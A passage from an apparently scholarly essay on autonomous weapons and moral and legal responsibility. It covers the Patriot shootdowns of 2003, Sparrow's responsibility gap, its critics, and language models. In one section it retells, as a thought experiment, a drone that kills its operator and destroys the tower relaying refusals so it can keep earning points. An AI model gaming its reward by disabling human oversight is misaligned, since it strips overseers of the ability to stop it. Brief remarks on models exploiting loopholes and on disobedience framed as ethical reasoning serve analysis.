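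Giving civilian lives even a tiny weight in the machine's objective would save everyone in the clinic. The hard part is that someone has to think of civilians when writing the objective, and the machine then has to estimate how many are there. The corrected objective would still give no weight to anything else it omits, such as the patients who will need the clinic next week.

This argument shows only that nothing in the objective prevents harm, not that harm will follow. If the munition had just one approach, it could not select a more accurate one that killed more people. The danger grows with the number of options a machine can search, because the highest-scoring option is then more likely to be extreme in some way that nobody measured.

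Weapons that merely match sensor readings to a target profile maximise nothing, but they are just as indifferent to whatever the profile leaves out.

### The drone that never killed its operator

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference a story about a simulated drone assigned to destroy surface-to-air missiles. In the story, as reported in Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), a human operator gave the final "go" or "no-go". The drone had been trained with points for destroying missiles and missed out on them when the operator refused, so it attacked the operator. When the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the refusals.

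None of this happened, and the Air Force denied running any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that on 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, added a notice to its website saying that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke". Hamilton now described the story as a thought experiment. "We've never run that experiment," he told the society, adding that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

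The story is a reasonable thought experiment, but it is not evidence of how any drone behaves, and it depends on a particular mistake in the scoring. The drone gains from silencing its operator only if it still earns points for unapproved strikes, so designers could remove that incentive by rewarding only approved ones. The drone must also be able to work out that the refusals come through the tower, which is far beyond a weapon that compares camera images with stored examples. The second half of the story is more instructive, because the trainers penalised the one bad outcome they had seen but left the incentive behind it in place. Researchers can now test whether language models find such loopholes instead of relying on an anecdote.

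### One instruction, applied to anyone

The anti-personnel mine is the purest example of a machine that follows instructions literally. Its only instruction is to explode when someone steps on it or comes close enough. Because it does not classify people at all, it responds to a soldier, a farmer and a child in the same way, and it continues to do so after the war has ended and the people who laid it have left.

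In December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty in Ottawa banning anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China did not join. The treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person. A soldier may still lawfully detonate a charge with the same explosive and fragments by hand while watching the target, because the ban covers mines that victims set off themselves.

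This makes the treaty a useful precedent for people who want to ban autonomous weapons, since it shows that states can outlaw a weapon because of how it selects its victims. But mines also drew opposition because they last for decades. A loitering munition that expires after two hours does not have that problem, and it may be able to tell a truck from a person. The precedent fits best when an autonomous weapon attacks people and its sensors cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.

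### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army used Patriot batteries to intercept ballistic missiles. The batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar. Late on 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile destroyed it, killing the pilot and the navigator.

The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile based on its flight profile and its failure to answer an identification signal, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The classification criteria covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, rather than the much narrower threat from Iraq, and were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land. The aircraft's transponder had a fault,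 probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot battery had no codes loaded for a second, unencrypted identification system that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew knew little about what else was in the sky.

The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The inquiry noted that the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning largely cut off from its headquarters. People approved the launch, but the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so their approval was a weak check on the computer's mistake.

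American and British officials stressed different causes of the misidentification. US Central Command attributed it to the Tornado's transponder, found no negligence by the crew and disciplined nobody (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the broad criteria and weak rules of engagement were also causes. Both governments agreed that the crew had followed the rules.

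In the second shootdown, in early April, a machine carried out an order in a way the officer who gave it never intended. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the incident. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years and led a review for the Army after the shootdowns. After the loss of the Tornado, batteries kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18. Its pilot, Nathan White, died.

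A person who received that order would probably have understood that the officer wanted only to be ready, or asked. The system had no way to detect this. The safeguard added after the Tornado was shot down also made the mistake easier, because it made a routine order to get ready the last step before firing.

Despite these errors, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, which the board put at about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. With 60 batteries in operation, there were potentially millions of occasions to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. If there were two million, an error rate of one in a million would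 produce two such mistakes. With so many opportunities for error, even the "infrequent" malfunctions that Samuel had set aside as an exception killed three airmen.

The board found that the largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It wanted operators to have more control, which takes time. Hawley, who had warned the Army about relying on the automatic mode in 1992, traces it to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. After White's death, the Air Force required batteries to get its permission before firing, even in self-defence. Fortunately, no more ballistic missiles came, but Hawley points out that they often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission.

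An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order, saying he should have aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the military took more than 20 months to release its report on White's death. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the young operators responsible.

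## Whether the machine itself can be responsible, from 2004

Officials who investigated the Patriot shootdowns treated the weapon as a tool and looked for mistakes by the people who had designed it, trained its crews or used it. In 2004, the year the British inquiry reported, Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that with some machines such a search would find nobody to blame. A responsibility gap is a wrongful harm for which it would be unfair to blame any person or machine.

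### Machines that learn in use

Matthias starts from the usual view that people can be responsible only for what they control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down the house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

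No manual can do this for a machine that changes its own rules as it works. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that photographs the ground it crosses, records how hard the crossing was, and avoids ground that looks hard to cross. One day it drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to go there. The programmer can answer that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars.

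A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. If it runs on a neural network, its designers cannot see what it has learned or, more importantly, what it has failed to learn. Even if they can prove that a lift controller's average waiting times will eventually become as short as possible, it may still leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. Matthias did not want to ban such machines, because he thought simpler ones could not do the work. He wanted some way to deal with the responsibility gap in law and morality.

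Matthias moves rather quickly from errors nobody can predict to errors nobody controls. A manufacturer who knows that a lift's controller will strand somebody sooner or later can still decide whether to sell the lift. Matthias grants in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. His argument also applies to fewer weapons than its fame might suggest. The Patriot applied fixed criteria in 2003, and a Harpy attacks radars by a rule that its user knows.

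### Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the gap into an argument against using these weapons at all. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms to surrender. Its sensors worked and its orders were clear. It had reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. The argument runs roughly as follows:

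1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon cannot justly bear it, because they could neither predict nor control the weapon's choices.
3. The commander cannot justly bear it, because the order influenced those choices without determining them.
4. The machine cannot bear it, because nobody can punish a machine.
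5. There is no other candidate, so an army may not use such a weapon.

Sparrow argues that respect for the enemy requires someone to be responsible for killing them. An army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that war produces accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He includes anti-personnel mines because nobody decides who will step on them.

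Sparrow also says that when a device has little or no autonomy, any responsibility for the outcome belongs to the person who put it there. Mines are therefore an awkward example, because someone is responsible for a mine but nobody chose its victim. The same is true of any weapon that follows its orders literally. A victim's relatives might reasonably care both about who is responsible and about whether anyone chose the victim.

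He compares programmers to parents, who do not answer for what their children do after leaving home. Commanders are a harder case, because an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow replies that armies buy "smart" weapons because they are supposed to be more reliable than shells. If the weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks, blaming the officer means blaming someone for another's decision. (Many critics have since argued that commanders or manufacturers do deserve the blame.)

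Others reject the requirement that someone be responsible. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses two such replies. Stephen Kershnar points out that a person who is about to die of natural causes may still use force to defend others, although nobody will be left to hold to account for a mistake. The essay answers that a dead person can still have deserved blame. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare autonomous weapons to bridges. If engineers correctly build a bridge to withstand a 500-year rain and a 1,000-year rain destroys it, nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would allow weapons that endanger civilians less than human armies do, as long as the risk is as low as technology permits.

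The essay objects that an army could say the same of a better-trained battalion, and people would still want to know whether one of its soldiers deserved punishment for committing a war crime. The objection is good if the machine chooses as a soldier does, but it doesn't apply to a weapon that matches sensor readings to a target profile. The essay accepts the bridge comparison for weapons of that kind.

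### Suffering, understanding and child soldiers

According to Sparrow, anyone who deserves blame also deserves punishment, so a machine can be responsible only if it is at least conceivable to punish it. Its owners could dock any wages it earned, lock it up, send shocks through its damage sensors, or destroy it. He doubts that any of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that moved people as human suffering does. For him, people would have truly punished a machine only if, on learning that it was the wrong one, they would feel that they had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation.

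A machine that passed this test would be a moral person. There would then be little point in sending it to war, because armies wanted robots to avoid risking soldiers, and the machine would itself be a soldier. Sparrow believes that no machine will ever pass, however brilliant its decisions in battle.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Whoever sends a child into battle does not fully control whom the child chooses to shoot, yet the child is not an appropriate target for punishment. This problem remains even when the child is reliable, since a child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow concludes that some beings fall between tools and full moral agents. The people who set them in motion are no longer responsible for their actions, but the beings cannot be held responsible either. He finds it easy to imagine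 machines becoming more than tools, but hard to imagine them becoming full moral agents.

The comparison weakens his claim about suffering, because children can suffer. He says that children are not fit for punishment because they do not grasp the full moral significance of what they do, and so cannot connect the punishment with the crime. The same lack of understanding might excuse a machine. Whether it can suffer would then matter only if understanding depends on suffering. The comparison also fits badly with his view of commanders, since most people would blame whoever armed the child.

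### The case for punishing robots

The essay in The Gradient accepts that future military robots will not feel pain but argues that they could still deserve punishment. A robot that works among people will make mistakes and need to learn from people's criticism. The essay proposes that a state it calls "machine guilt" would make this possible. This state would represent an action as wrong, register how serious the wrong was, and cause the robot to revise its assessment of similar actions. It would not have to be unpleasant. The essay argues that people blame each other partly to mark an act as wrong and partly to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. A robot with machine guilt could do wrong and acknowledge it, so it could deserve blame.

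Punishment in the strict sense may require harm, so the essay coins "punishment*" for disabling or destroying a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. This could serve many of the purposes people give for punishing each other, including deterrence, education and restoring trust. It could not satisfy a wish to see the wrongdoer in pain, but the essay treats that as an objection to the wish, not to punishment*.

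In the essay's example, the aircraft bombed the surrendering soldiers because enemy troops had recently faked a surrender and then attacked. Punishment* might teach it not to repeat the act, but a software update could do the same. The essay also concedes that designers could build a robot that revises itself as soon as someone tells it it did wrong. Punishment* would then add very little for the machine, although it might still serve some purpose for the people watching.

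People are willing to blame robots. In an experiment that The Gradient describes, participants played a game in which they had to find seven items. A robot called Robovie acted as judge and insisted that they had found only five, however many they had found. Afterwards, 65% of them held Robovie at least somewhat accountable, while nobody said the same of a vending machine. But the experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, so the participants were blaming a machine that hadn't made the decision.

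*Robot Criminals* makes a legal case for prosecuting robots that meet certain conditions. A conviction would censure the wrong and might relieve victims' distress, and a prosecution might help to identify the people at fault. The article adds that convicting a robot should not absolve its manufacturers, trainers or owners. That might be hard to keep to in practice, because Wiener's official, who wants to avoid responsibility for a terrible decision, could blame the robot instead.

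### Moral agents that answer for nothing

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, separate doing wrong from being responsible for it. They count something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it does so. In what they call "mind-less morality", an agent is a moral agent if its actions can be good or evil, even if it has no free will or mental states.

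A munition that follows its orders literally fails Floridi and Sanders's test for agency because its rules never change. One that learned from each flight might pass, depending on how closely an observer looked. Someone watching only its flight path would see its rules change with experience, while an engineer reading the code might see one fixed procedure for learning. Floridi and Sanders accept this and make agency relative to a "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to track. At a given level, they set a threshold and call an agent good if all its actions respect it and evil if any action violates it. This suits software with numerical outputs better than it suits the rule of proportionality, which sets no numerical limit.

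Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, holds that anything subject to moral standards is accountable under them, so a moral agent that isn't accountable for anything is a contradiction. Much of this disagreement is about how to use the word "agent". Floridi and Sanders give an army a way to judge a weapon's conduct bad and withdraw the weapon without first deciding whether it has a mind, but this doesn't meet Sparrow's demand that someone bear responsibility for the deaths.

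In *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, Thomas Hellström (2012) asks when people will in fact hold robots responsible. He introduces the term "autonomous power" for the amount and level of actions, interactions and decisions that something can carry out on its own. A landmine is fully autonomous, but it can do only one thing in response to one signal, so its autonomous power is very low. Hellström predicts that people will assign robots more responsibility as their autonomous power grows.

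The studies Hellström cites give the prediction some support. In 1995, 21% of participants held a computer morally responsible for errors such as giving patients too much radiation. In a later experiment, people blamed a delivery robot more when it decided for itself than when it asked for confirmation. People also blamed robots less when the robots explained their behaviour. Hellström also answers Sparrow, suggesting that punishing a robot might make sense if it learned from praise and blame. But he warns that people may be inclined to blame robots without justification, and he wants designers to know what encourages this.

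### Aims that someone else installed

Arguments that robots cannot be responsible often rest on their lack of some capacity, and engineers reply that they will build it into the next generation. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) grant for the sake of argument that engineers could build in any capacity, including consciousness and emotions. They argue that the robot would still not be responsible, because of how it acquired those capacities.

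Hakli and Mäkelä borrow an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann works at philosophy twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth, after careful thought, values many other things more. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. The two now have the same relevant psychology, but Mele considers only Ann autonomous, because a value is not authentically a person's own if it was forced on her without her arranging it and she cannot get rid of it. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot is in Beth's position. Learning does not change this, they say, because the robot would have no motive to learn without some objective, such as a reward to maximise, and its engineers chose that objective. They defended the same view in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019).

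One objection is that genes and upbringing also give people drives they did not choose. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of cause matters, and that engineering resembles brainwashing more than growing up. The resemblance is less clear than they suggest, because brainwashing replaced values Beth already had, whereas a robot has none until its makers supply them. Hakli and Mäkelä also note that on Mele's account compulsion does not require a manipulator, which makes it harder to explain why the dislike of pain that evolution gave people does not count as compelled.

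It may matter more that people have many values and can use some to criticise others. Armies deliberately train soldiers to obey, but Calley still knew that he had to treat prisoners with respect, and the court expected him to act on that knowledge. A machine with a single objective has no other values with which to criticise it.

In Beth's case the dean is clearly to blame. If engineers fix a weapon's aims so firmly that the weapon is excused from blame, they cannot easily claim to have lost control of those aims, as parents can with grown children. But they may still fail to foresee how the weapon will pursue those aims, as Wiener warned with his war game.

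Michael Robillard, in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, thinks it is confused to say that a machine decides for itself without counting it as a full agent. If the weapon is not a moral agent, people are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known what it would do and could have acted differently. If nobody could have known, the harm was an accident, like any unforeseeable malfunction. If the weapon is an agent, it is itself responsible, and it may also have rights that its owners violate by reprogramming it or sending it to fight. Robillard sees no special gap in responsibility in either case, and he fears that talk of one encourages designers to stop examining their own conduct.

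Robillard is probably right about the danger. But he also says that a weapon with some autonomy would be responsible in proportion to how much it had. If autonomy comes in degrees, a machine can be partly an agent, and it could again fall into the category where Sparrow places children. Robillard could say that adults bear whatever share of the responsibility the child does not, but he would need to argue for this, because excusing one person does not by itself make anyone else guilty.

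### What happens as a machine gains latitude

If the munition hunting for launchers executes its commands literally, it has no latitude, so it makes no sense to blame it for striking beside the clinic. Its user, however, knows what rule it will apply and is responsible for applying that rule where people live. If engineers instead give the munition the commander's purpose and allow it to wait, approach from another side or leave the launcher alone, it no longer simply executes commands and comes closer to exercising judgment. But its user can then no longer predict exactly what it will do.

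Machines can be ranked by how much latitude they have in carrying out commands, with literal execution at zero. Up to some point *a*, it is fair to blame the user for what the machine does, and from some point *b* it is fair to blame the machine. Sparrow's gap is the range between *a* and *b*, where it is fair to blame neither. Robillard in effect claims that *a* and *b* are the same point. Both can agree that a literal executor falls below *a*, where it is fair to blame the user.

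Where *a* lies depends on what the user needs to predict. A passenger who asks a taxi driver for the airport cannot predict every turn but can be fairly sure of arriving. A munition that may wait for the launcher to drive away is harder to predict from minute to minute, but its user might be more confident that nobody in the clinic will die. The user of a munition that follows its command literally often cannot predict the result, even knowing the rule it will follow, because the user does not know what is beside the launcher. Some latitude could therefore increase the user's control over the outcome and move *a* further up the scale than Sparrow assumes. This holds only if the machine uses its latitude well, and it may make mistakes that nobody thought to test for.

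Suppose that the munition has this latitude and attacks beside the clinic for reasons that nobody can reconstruct. If the commander had little evidence of how it behaves near civilians, launching it was reckless, and the commander is to blame for the launch even if they did not foresee the strike. If the munition had passed thorough tests in similar conditions, the commander may have done nothing wrong. In that case, the munition is to blame if it is a full moral agent. If it is not a moral agent, the deaths were a terrible accident, even if they look like a crime, and they do not fit the definition of a responsibility gap because nobody did wrong.

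So a true responsibility gap remains only for a machine with enough judgment to do wrong but too little to be held responsible for it. No weapon now in use seems to be like that. Giving other machines more latitude mostly shifts the blame from the strike to the earlier decisions to build, test and launch the weapon. Because many people take part in those decisions, each can more easily feel that someone else is at fault.

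Sparrow could still object that the dead soldiers' relatives get no answer. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes being answerable, which means owing an explanation and justification of one's conduct, from being blameworthy, which means being a fit target of resentment or indignation. Someone who sets an AI system's agenda owes the explanation first and is exposed to blame only if that explanation fails. Even if the commander did nothing wrong, they can owe the families an account of why they launched the munition and what they knew about it. That gives the families much of what Sparrow says they are entitled to, though it may not give them anyone to blame.

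### Language models that object to an order

A language model is software trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. If a commander asked a current model to approve the launcher strike, it might mention the 12 people in the clinic and recommend waiting. The literal munition could never do that, and the model would appear to be responding to a moral reason.

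Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a language model is not responsible for anything it produces, because responsibility requires an agent that makes commitments. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it and must regard its actions as its own. A thermometer that reads 22°C seems to be about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake. Keshet considers language models to be like the thermometer. They calculate a probability for every possible next token and usually pick one partly at random, which Keshet does not count as choosing. In Keshet's view, models that write out their reasoning first are doing more of the same.

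Keshet's account of how models work proves less than he suggests. He allows that human thoughts may be physical processes, and a description of a brain as cells passing signals would not include commitment either. Developers also now routinely train models by having them generate answers, scoring the answers, and adjusting the models to produce more of what scored well, although Keshet says that training uses no sampling. This does not make a model responsible. If anything, it supports Hakli and Mäkelä's argument, because the scoring gives the model aims it did not choose.

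Keshet is more persuasive about commitment. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without treating either statement as binding. People contradict themselves too, but others can hold them to what they said before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and lack a stable one of their own. It adds that a good answer to a moral question does not show that the model has the understanding and concern that would normally lie behind it. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* distinguishes conforming to a norm from adhering to it, and argues that only something that can adhere to norms can be held accountable. It cites Millière's (2025) criticism that current training produces only "shallow alignment"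 with norms.

It may still be possible for a machine to be responsible. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that moral agency requires four capacities, none of which requires conscious experience: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons, and moral understanding. For example, people can believe that Switzerland is a country, or want a marker to write on a whiteboard, without feeling anything. If she is right, Sparrow was wrong to make suffering a condition of responsibility. But she does not claim that existing systems have moral concepts. Having them may require using them as flexibly as people do.

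*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) instead treats moral agency as a status that people give each other when they keep track of each other's commitments. A machine would then become an agent by being given that status, whatever its capacities. This explains why people disagree so much about what is inside the machine, but the theory is risky to apply to weapons because an army has an obvious interest in assigning responsibility to something that cannot be imprisoned.

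A better test is whether the reasons a model gives govern what it does. If the model controls the munition, it should be more willing to strike when the clinic is empty, and its decision should stay the same when someone merely rewords the order. A model that objects eloquently and then fires anyway fails this test. A soldier who did so would be more blameworthy for having objected, because the objection would show that he understood. It is still uncertain whether a model's objection, or any regret it expresses afterwards, shows such understanding.

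Passing the test would be good evidence that the model responds to reasons, but its makers would still have chosen what it responds to. In *Against Safety and Alignment*, Schwitzgebel (2025) discusses Klara, the devoted artificial companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. He thinks nobody should build a machine so subservient, because it would lack proper self-respect, but that this failing is not Klara's fault. The same could be said of a weapon built never to object. In *Moral Responsibility or Obedience*, Boland (2025) criticises safety practices that treat obedience as a substitute for ethics, and interprets some disobedience by AI systems as early ethical reasoning. That seems premature, since a machine can also disobey because it misread the order.

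Current models therefore meet more of the conditions for responsibility than the munition does, but there is no good case yet for blaming them. Even if a future model did deserve blame, that might not reduce its commander's share. Hellström points out that responsibility is not a fixed quantity that people divide among themselves. The Leipzig court convicted Dithmar and Boldt for their part in firing on the lifeboats, and their guilt did not reduce Patzig's.

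## Which people answer for what the machine did, from 2007

Sparrow argued that the commander of an autonomous weapon cannot fairly be blamed for its attacks because the commander does not control whom it attacks. Some philosophers who replied looked for a person who still deserves the blame, and others argued that an army does not always need someone to blame. Lawyers face the same problem with weapons and software already in service, where dozens of people may contribute to a strike without any one of them seeming to have decided on it.

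### Controlling a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that responsibility requires control and asks what a commander controls. He defines a commander as controlling an outcome if it would occur in every relevantly similar situation in which they gave a certain order, and in none in which they did not. Making the outcome more likely isn't enough.

A commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound at a set time has this kind of control over the bombing. Suppose the commander instead orders the weapon to patrol a large region and attack any legitimate target, with no radio contact. In some similar situations the weapon would hit a different target, or none, so the commander does not control whether it hits the particular target it does. But the commander controls whether the weapon flies, and therefore whether it puts anyone below at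 risk. Himmelreich calls what the commander controls a "probabilistic outcome" and argues that this control helps make the commander responsible.

Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but nobody would excuse him. Since most commanders have better intentions, Himmelreich also describes a mountain-rescue leader who sends rangers on a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber. The climber and a ranger die. The leader may have decided well, but still has to answer for taking the risk and perhaps apologise. If the leader was negligent or reckless, blame is appropriate too.

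Suppose tests of the launcher-hunting munition suggest that one flight in 200 will end in a strike beside civilians. The commander cannot know which flight that will be, but they control whether to impose that 0.5% risk by launching it.

On this answer, however, commanders are responsible only for the risks they take, not for the deaths that result. A commander whose munition kills 12 people in a clinic is no more responsible than one who took the same risk and hit an empty road. Himmelreich roughly accepts this. He thinks people are right to hold the commander responsible but wrong to be sure that the commander is responsible for that particular bombing.

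He also notes that other philosophers would avoid this result. Some believe in moral luck, the idea that people can be responsible for outcomes beyond their control. Others trace responsibility for a harm the person didn't control back to an earlier act that they did, as most people do with a drunk driver. Tracing seems the better account of a launch order, and it gives the victims' relatives someone who is responsible for the deaths themselves.

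The more serious difficulty, which Himmelreich mostly sets aside, is that commanders may not know the risk. Matthias's original complaint was that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do. A commander who has no idea whether the risk is one in 200 or one in 200,000 controls it only in a weak sense. Commanders who could have found out are at fault for not asking, but if the army withheld the test results, someone higher up is at fault. Himmelreich also limits his claim to commanders who had a real choice about deploying the weapon, which a lieutenant ordered to launch may not have.

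### How much risk an army may impose

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that the responsibility gap Sparrow described would arise in war. They take up his comparison with child soldiers and point to Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children. Kony is responsible for the killings those children carried out, even though some of them were nearly old enough to know better. Similarly, in an innocent task such as driving, an adult who hands a learner the car keys and stays at home is negligent, however close the learner is to passing the test. In their view, people who deploy a nearly competent machine are responsible in the same way.

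But they find a different gap. Every engineered system has what they call a tolerance level, which is how reliable it morally has to be, given its value, the cost of making it safer and who suffers when it fails. Their example is a malaria drug that is acceptable only if it causes hallucinations in no more than 1 patient in 1,000. One hallucinating patient does not show whether the drug meets that standard. If it does, nobody is to blame for that patient's suffering, although the company that sells the drug may owe compensation. Similarly, if morality allows a weapon that attacks one civilian for every 100 fighters, nobody is to blame for the attack on that civilian.

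Simpson and Müller set two conditions for using such a weapon: it must endanger enemy civilians less than an all-human army would, and as little as technology allows. These conditions don't rest on a simple count of lives. If 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, which lowers the expected deaths to 20. Another cuts the risk for 19 million people to 1 in 19 million but raises it for the remaining million to 1 in 100,000. This lowers the expected deaths to 11, yet the policy seems unfair because it puts a million people at greater risk for the sake of the others.

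They argue that autonomous weapons can avoid this unfairness because the soldiers who stay at home no longer face any risk and the enemy's civilians face less than before. The civilians are like villagers below a new dam, who might drown if it bursts but were more likely to drown in the floods before it was built.

But an average can hide an unfair policy. Suppose an all-human army would kill 100 out of a million civilians, with the risk spread evenly, so that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. An army with autonomous weapons kills only 50, but 40 of them are among the 50,000 people who drive a truck that looks like a military one. The drivers' risk is now 1 in 1,250, eight times the original risk, while everyone else is much safer. By Simpson and Müller's standard, the army would have to justify the weapon to the truck drivers, and it could not do so by citing the lower total.

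The dam also differs from the weapon in that nobody causes the floods, while an army that offers foreign civilians a lower risk is itself the source of the danger. If safer warfare makes its government more willing to fight, the fair comparison may be between war with the weapon and no war at all. Still, the two conditions seem right as a minimum. They also create a duty to count the civilians a weapon kills, which armies often neglect. Without that count, nobody can tell whether the weapon is within its tolerance level, so the army cannot claim that a death was one of the permissible errors.

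### Accepting blame in advance, or sharing it

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every killing in war. They propose that a person of high standing accept in advance what they call "blank check" responsibility for whatever the weapon does, even if nothing else connects that person to the deaths. In return, the person gets the prestige of the office.

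A person can agree to be punished, but it is much less clear that anyone can agree to deserve it. A father who promises to pay for any window his daughter breaks has to pay, but his promise doesn't make him guilty of breaking it. A court that jailed a general for a strike the general could neither foresee nor prevent would be doing deliberately what Yamashita's defenders accused the Americans of doing to him. The general would have volunteered, though, and the arrangement might do some good, since officers who risked prison would presumably want to see the test results before signing. An officer who signed without reading them would be to blame in the ordinary way for doing so. The proposal therefore works well as a rule about who must explain the strike and resign, but less well as an account of guilt.

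Schieman thinks ordinary just-war judgement suffices because the weapon is a tool. This fits a munition that follows its orders literally and whose user knows the rule it will apply. But good judgement depends on good information. A careful officer can weigh military advantage against civilian harm correctly and still kill people in a clinic because the map was wrong.

The philosopher Seumas Miller argues that the people who design, buy, authorise and launch a weapon all contribute knowingly to a joint undertaking, and that each is responsible for the result together with the others. In his view, the army itself is not an additional responsible party. This account describes modern attacks better than one in which a single commander acts alone.

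Critics of such views usually worry that responsibility will be diluted, so that if 200 people contribute, each may feel half a per cent guilty. Hellström's observation that responsibility is not a fixed quantity answers this well enough, since 200 people can each be fully to blame. It's harder to answer the worry that people can each do a reasonable job with what they have been told while another office holds the fact that would have stopped them. Miller can say that someone was responsible for bringing the information together, but in a large organisation that job may not have been assigned to anyone.

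### What courts can do

Command responsibility, the seemingly obvious legal route, fails because it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime. The munition commits no crime when it strikes beside the clinic, and the commander cannot refer it for prosecution. Judges could extend the doctrine to hold commanders responsible for what they should have known about a machine's behaviour. But they would then be convicting people for carelessness without any underlying crime, which the states that wrote the Rome Statute did not agree to.

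A prosecutor can instead charge the commander with launching an unlawful attack. This charge doesn't depend on a subordinate's guilt, but the prosecutor must prove the commander's state of mind.

Deliberate attacks on civilians are plainly war crimes, and reckless ones probably are too. Kumar (2026) cites the authorities for this in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* According to the ICRC's study of customary law, a war crime must be wilful, and recklessness counts as wilful. In 2003 judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese gave the example of someone who shells a town without wanting any civilians to die, but takes a high and unjustifiable risk of killing them. That person closely resembles Himmelreich's commander, who is to blame for a risk.

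Scholars disagree about whether recklessness is sufficient, and the American military generally takes "wilfully" to mean deliberately. After American forces repeatedly struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. It declined to call this a war crime, saying that the label is typically reserved for intentional acts. American military law has no separate list of war crimes, so prosecutors have to charge ordinary offences such as murder or manslaughter, which fit mistaken air strikes badly.

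Much bad conduct falls short of recklessness. Rona (2026) points out in *The Iranian School Strike* that an army can break the law of war without anyone committing a war crime. The most relevant example is failing to take feasible precautions. In the Asser Institute interview *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the researcher Marta Bo explains that such a failure is not in itself a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence that the attackers were reckless.

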